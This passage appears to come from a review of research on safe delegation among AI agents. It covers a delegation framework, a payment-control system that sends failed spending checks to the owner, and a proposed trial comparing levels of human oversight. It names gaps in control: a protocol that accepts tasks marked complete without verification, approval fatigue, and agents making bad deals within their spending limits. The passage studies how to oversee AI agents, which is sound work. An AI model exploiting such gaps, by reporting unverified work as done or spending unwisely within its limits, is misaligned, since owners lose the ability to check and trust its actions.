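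The framework is also still a design. Tomašev and colleagues' paper contains no experiment, although *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) calls it an empirical study. *SBD* extends the framework with a system that learns how much to delegate in each situation and a formula for dividing accountability among agents. Current technical standards lack parts of the framework. For example, Tomašev and colleagues note that Google's A2A standard for communication between agents lets a task marked as complete go through without further verification.

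Wang (2026), in *AESP*, comes closer to putting the framework into practice by building payment software that matches many of its requirements. Before an agent spends money, the software checks eight conditions, including the amount, the recipient and the remaining budget. Payments that fail these checks go to the owner for review, and raising a spending limit requires biometric confirmation. Wang has not yet reported how many unauthorised payments the software stops or how many legitimate ones it delays, and lists approval fatigue as an unsolved problem. A spending limit also can't stop an agent from agreeing to a bad price that falls within the limit.

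A fair trial would give the same tasks to three kinds of chain: one with a person at every link, one with people only at critical decisions, and one with a single final check. Researchers could plant errors in the code and use past price changes whose results they know but the participants don't. They would compare how many errors remained and how many hours of human work each arrangement required.
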